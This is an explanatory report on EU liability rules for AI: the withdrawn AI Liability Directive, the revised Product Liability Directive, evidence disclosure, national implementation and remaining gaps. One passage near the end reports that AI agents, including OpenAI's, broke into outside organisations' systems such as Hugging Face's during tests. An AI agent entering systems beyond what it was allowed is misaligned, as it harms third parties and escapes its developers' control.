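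The CCBE has no known comment on the 2022 texts, including on how they would affect legal professional privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. Privilege could easily become an issue. For example, the pump's maker might have asked its lawyers before the accident whether a known dosing problem required a recall. Their advice would be highly relevant to fault, but companies might stop asking such questions if claimants could read the answers.

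The AILD did not mention privilege, whereas the EU's 2014 directive on damages for breaches of competition law requires courts to give full effect to it when they order disclosure. Under the AILD, judges could probably have protected the legal advice through national procedural law or as a legitimate interest of the maker. An explicit rule would have been safer, because the AILD's examples of such interests concerned trade secrets and public security.

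### Evidence that a victim cannot interpret

Even after full disclosure, the patient may need an expert to read thousands of pages of logs and test results, and neither directive provides money for one. Under the AILD, the maker could defeat the presumption only if the patient had reasonable access to both evidence and expertise, so handing over unreadable files should not have been enough. The new PLD addresses the problem more directly with its rule on understandable evidence, although a judge may decide that a clear explanation would cost too much.

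Much of the disclosed material would show whether the maker had followed the rules, but not why the pump gave a particular dose. The presumptions reduce this problem, because they exist partly to spare the claimant from having to explain the dose. She faces more difficulty when the breach itself is technical. To show that the pump's accuracy was not "appropriate", for example, she may need an expert to compare it with other pumps and explain what error rate is acceptable.

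A right to disclosure is of little use to people who don't know that AI was involved in a decision about them. To request evidence under Article 3, a person had to suspect a specific high-risk AI system of causing harm, but a rejected job applicant may not know that the employer used one. In June 2020 the CCBE had recommended telling people when a decision affecting them involves AI, so that they can defend their rights.

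The *AILD withdrawal Joint Open Letter* (2025), published by the digital rights organisation CDT and others after the Commission announced the withdrawal, argued that proving an AI operator's fault was too heavy a burden for most people. It asked for any replacement to include liability without fault. This would help the insulin patient against the hospital, whose staff may have done nothing wrong. It would do less for a consumer in the letter who cannot prove that an insurer's AI system harmed them. Liability without fault would not solve that problem of causation without disclosure or a presumption as well.

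## Why was the AI Liability Directive withdrawn, and what rules remain?

The Commission published both proposals on 28 September 2022, but the EU passed only the product directive. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on it on 14 December 2023, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council reach provisional agreement on product liability*. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) records that Parliament approved the text on 12 March 2024 and a corrected version on 17 September. The EU adopted the directive on 23 October 2024.

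### Why the AILD fell behind

The AILD relied on the AI Act for its definitions and for many of the duties behind its presumptions, so Parliament suspended work on it until the AI Act was final. In July 2024 European Commission staff sent member states an updated text, *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The changes mostly matched the wording to the AI Act, for example by calling organisations that use AI systems "deployers" instead of "users". By then Parliament had approved the revised Product Liability Directive, which covered software, but the Commission had barely changed its 2022 case for a second directive.

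Parliament's legal affairs committee, which led on the AILD, had asked Parliament's research service whether the EU still needed the directive. The service's study of 19 September 2024 concluded that it did, but proposed a much larger law. According to Covington & Burling's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive* (2024), the study recommended a regulation, which applies in every member state without national legislation. It would have covered all software, as well as harms that the product directive excludes, including discrimination and purely financial loss. It would also have extended the rules for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI, self-driving vehicles and more kinds of insurance.

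The study also proposed giving claimants more help with proof. A claimant could have obtained evidence by showing harm and the involvement of an AI system, without first making the whole claim plausible. If a hospital left nobody to supervise its AI insulin pumps, the court would have presumed that this failure caused a harmful dose. The study left open whether to add liability without fault and suggested assessing it separately.

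These proposals would have filled gaps in the AILD, but they probably made agreement harder. The Commission had described its draft as a minimally invasive first step, and Parliament was now considering a general law on software liability.

### The arguments in early 2025

Parliament's internal market committee, which had an advisory role, debated the AILD on 28 January 2025. Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative who drafted its opinion, wanted Parliament to reject the proposal. Agence Europe reported that he argued new legislation would harm business and the EU should first see the full effect of the revised Product Liability Directive. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, said that many of the people she had consulted wanted the Commission to withdraw the text because existing law covered every known case. The Social Democrats and the radical left supported the proposal.

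Hahn's argument missed the main purpose of the AILD. Existing law may well give a rejected job applicant a claim, but the AILD was meant to help the applicant prove it. Złotowski had a better argument, because the product directive would soon make many injury claims easier. But experience with that directive will reveal little about the claims it excludes, such as those brought by companies.

Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations, called for withdrawal in the same month. It warned that the vague conditions for disclosure would increase litigation and deter insurers from covering AI. It also said there was no proof that harms not covered by the product directive would be central to future AI claims. Insurers know what they are willing to cover, but they also benefit from fewer claims. The federation's worry that victims would not know which directive to use was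 less convincing, because people injured by ordinary products can already have both strict-liability and fault-based claims.

The Commission's case for the AILD was partly economic. In a 2020 survey of companies, liability was the external obstacle named most often by those that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so, at 43%. The Commission argued that companies trading across borders faced 27 liability regimes, and that several governments were considering their own AI rules. It estimated that common rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. That estimate deserves caution, because the AILD would have harmonised only some rules of proof and left 27 national definitions of fault in place.

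Axel Voss, the German centre-right MEP in charge of the file, wanted a regulation for this reason. But Insurance Europe said the negotiations on the product directive had shown how much governments wanted to keep control of their own liability law. Belgium's objections to the AILD's rules on early access to evidence also suggested this. According to the European Parliament, Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, was still interested in continuing work on the AILD.

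### The withdrawal

In February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the AILD. *AI Liability Directive*, Simmons & Simmons's interview with a member of Voss's staff, quotes the Commission's stated reason as "no foreseeable agreement". Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* also cites calls for simpler digital rules.

The Commission was making a prediction, because neither Parliament nor the Council had yet taken a formal position. Voss planned to publish his draft report on 4 June 2025, and the full Parliament was to vote in February 2026. Still, support was weak, and even Voss had said in January that he would consider dropping the text if it brought no benefit to businesses, consumers or member states.

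Voss nevertheless called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. He expected the patchwork of national laws to hurt European start-ups and help large technology companies. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, told Euronews (2025) that the proposal was meant to protect small firms and the public. Industry representatives replied that the new product rules already dealt with liability.

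Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, was among those who argued that more liability rules could stifle innovation and investment. Lagodinsky (2025), in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*, answered that scrapping the directive would bring about what the Commission wanted to avoid. The think tank CEPS also saw the loss of legal certainty as a threat to business, and argued for a regulation instead in *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU’s AI strategy* (2025). Both sides were guessing about investment, since no company had ever operated under the directive.

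In an opinion published in May 2025, the internal market committee called the AILD premature and unnecessary and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. The Commission's formal withdrawal appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October 2025 as notice C/2025/5423.

### When the new product rules start

A person injured by a defective AI product can claim under the new PLD only if the product was first placed on the EU market, or put into service there, after 8 December 2026. The original text of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) said "after 9 December", while the 1985 directive was to cover products from before that date, so neither directive would have covered a product launched on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap.

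Which rules apply depends on when the manufacturer first supplied the product on the EU market, not on when a customer bought it or when the accident happened. If a manufacturer supplied a delivery robot to an EU retailer in November 2026, the old rules apply even if a customer buys it in January and it injures someone in March. Because claims under the old rules expire only after ten years, both sets of rules will be in use until late 2036. Until then, two people injured by identical robots may have different rights to see the manufacturer's files. A substantial modification could bring an older robot under the new rules, but a routine software update probably would not.

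The new PLD also depends on national legislation. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed all 27 member states in late summer, when only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished legislating. The German parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria's justice ministry ended its consultation on a draft on 12 November, but the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. The table combines the survey with these two updates, and some other countries may have made progress since the summer.

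| Latest known position | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft prepared | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, but no published draft | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

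Austria is almost certain to miss the 9 December deadline. Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (2026) predicted significant delays in France, which took more than ten years to implement the 1985 directive. The firm expects French courts to interpret existing law in light of the new PLD in the meantime. That may help where a national rule is ambiguous, for example on whether "product" includes software. It is less likely to help where national law has no equivalent rule, because an injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company.

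The Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to the EU Court of Justice, but the procedure is slow. It starts with a letter of formal notice, which gives the government two months to reply. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reported that the Commission sent such letters over several other directives in September.

Rights will also vary among countries that implement the directive on time, even though it generally forbids stricter or weaker national rules. Finland and Sweden have drafted a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties" for the presumptions that help claimants in technically complex cases. Reed Smith doubts that the directive permits this and expects courts may have to decide.

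Denmark's draft law lets a court order a company to compile new documents from information it holds. Finland's draft lets a court decide only how the company presents existing evidence, and doesn't allow fines for disobeying, according to Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*. A Finnish manufacturer would still have a strong reason to comply, because withholding evidence triggers the directive's presumption of a defect.

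### What remains outside the product rules

Claimants still rely mainly on national fault law to sue people who use AI, such as the shop that sends out a delivery robot or the hospital that provides an insulin pump. Some national courts ease the claimant's burden of proof, but without the AILD no general EU rule requires them to do so for AI. A claimant with a contract may also be able to sue for its breach.

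The new PLD preserves national claims based on something other than a product's defectiveness, but it is less clear whether it also preserves claims that a manufacturer negligently sold a defective product. German law has long allowed such claims alongside strict liability, often with a presumption of negligence and without the €85 million cap in its old product liability rules. Cleary Gottlieb wrote in May that the German draft did not settle whether these negligence claims could continue. The doubt probably does not extend to claims by companies, because the directive harmonises protection only for natural persons.

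Data protection law, the other remaining route, covers distress as well as financial loss. A company that broke the rules must pay unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. But the claimant must show actual damage, because the EU Court of Justice distinguishes damage from the breach, according to the legal blog Transformative Private Law. If an insurer uses a customer's data lawfully but its system overestimates the risk, the customer may have no data protection claim for the higher premium.

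That customer has no claim under the new PLD either. The preamble published by the Council of the European Union states that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. Pure economic loss means losing money without injury or damage to property or data. The directive does cover lost wages after an injury, because they result from harm it recognises.

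This exclusion will matter more as people let AI agents spend money for them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses their agents cause. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable under the new PLD if a defect in the agent injures someone, but not if the agent buys the wrong shares. The customer would then have to rely on the contract, which may exclude liability for the loss, or on national fault law. The AILD would have made the claim easier to prove only if national law already allowed compensation for such a loss outside contract.

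### Calls to bring the AILD back

The debate resumed in 2026 after AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's agents, for example, entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new PLD would be of little use to a company in Hugging Face's position because only natural persons can claim under it for their own damage. A developer can also defend itself by proving that it neither placed the agent on the market nor put it into service. The AILD would at least have helped companies prove fault-based claims.

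In Parliament on 22 October 2026, Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats urged the Commission to revive the AILD. Van Sparrentak asked for a liability law that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, answered that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Jahangir (2026) reported in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Virkkunen had taken a similar position at a summit in Dublin the week before.

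The AI Act can prevent some of this harm. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from the developers of general-purpose AI and fine them. A fine does not compensate the company whose systems the developer's AI agent entered. That company still has to prove its case under national law, and the developer probably holds much of the evidence.

Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the Commission defended the withdrawal after calls to revive the directive. There is no known proposal to replace it.
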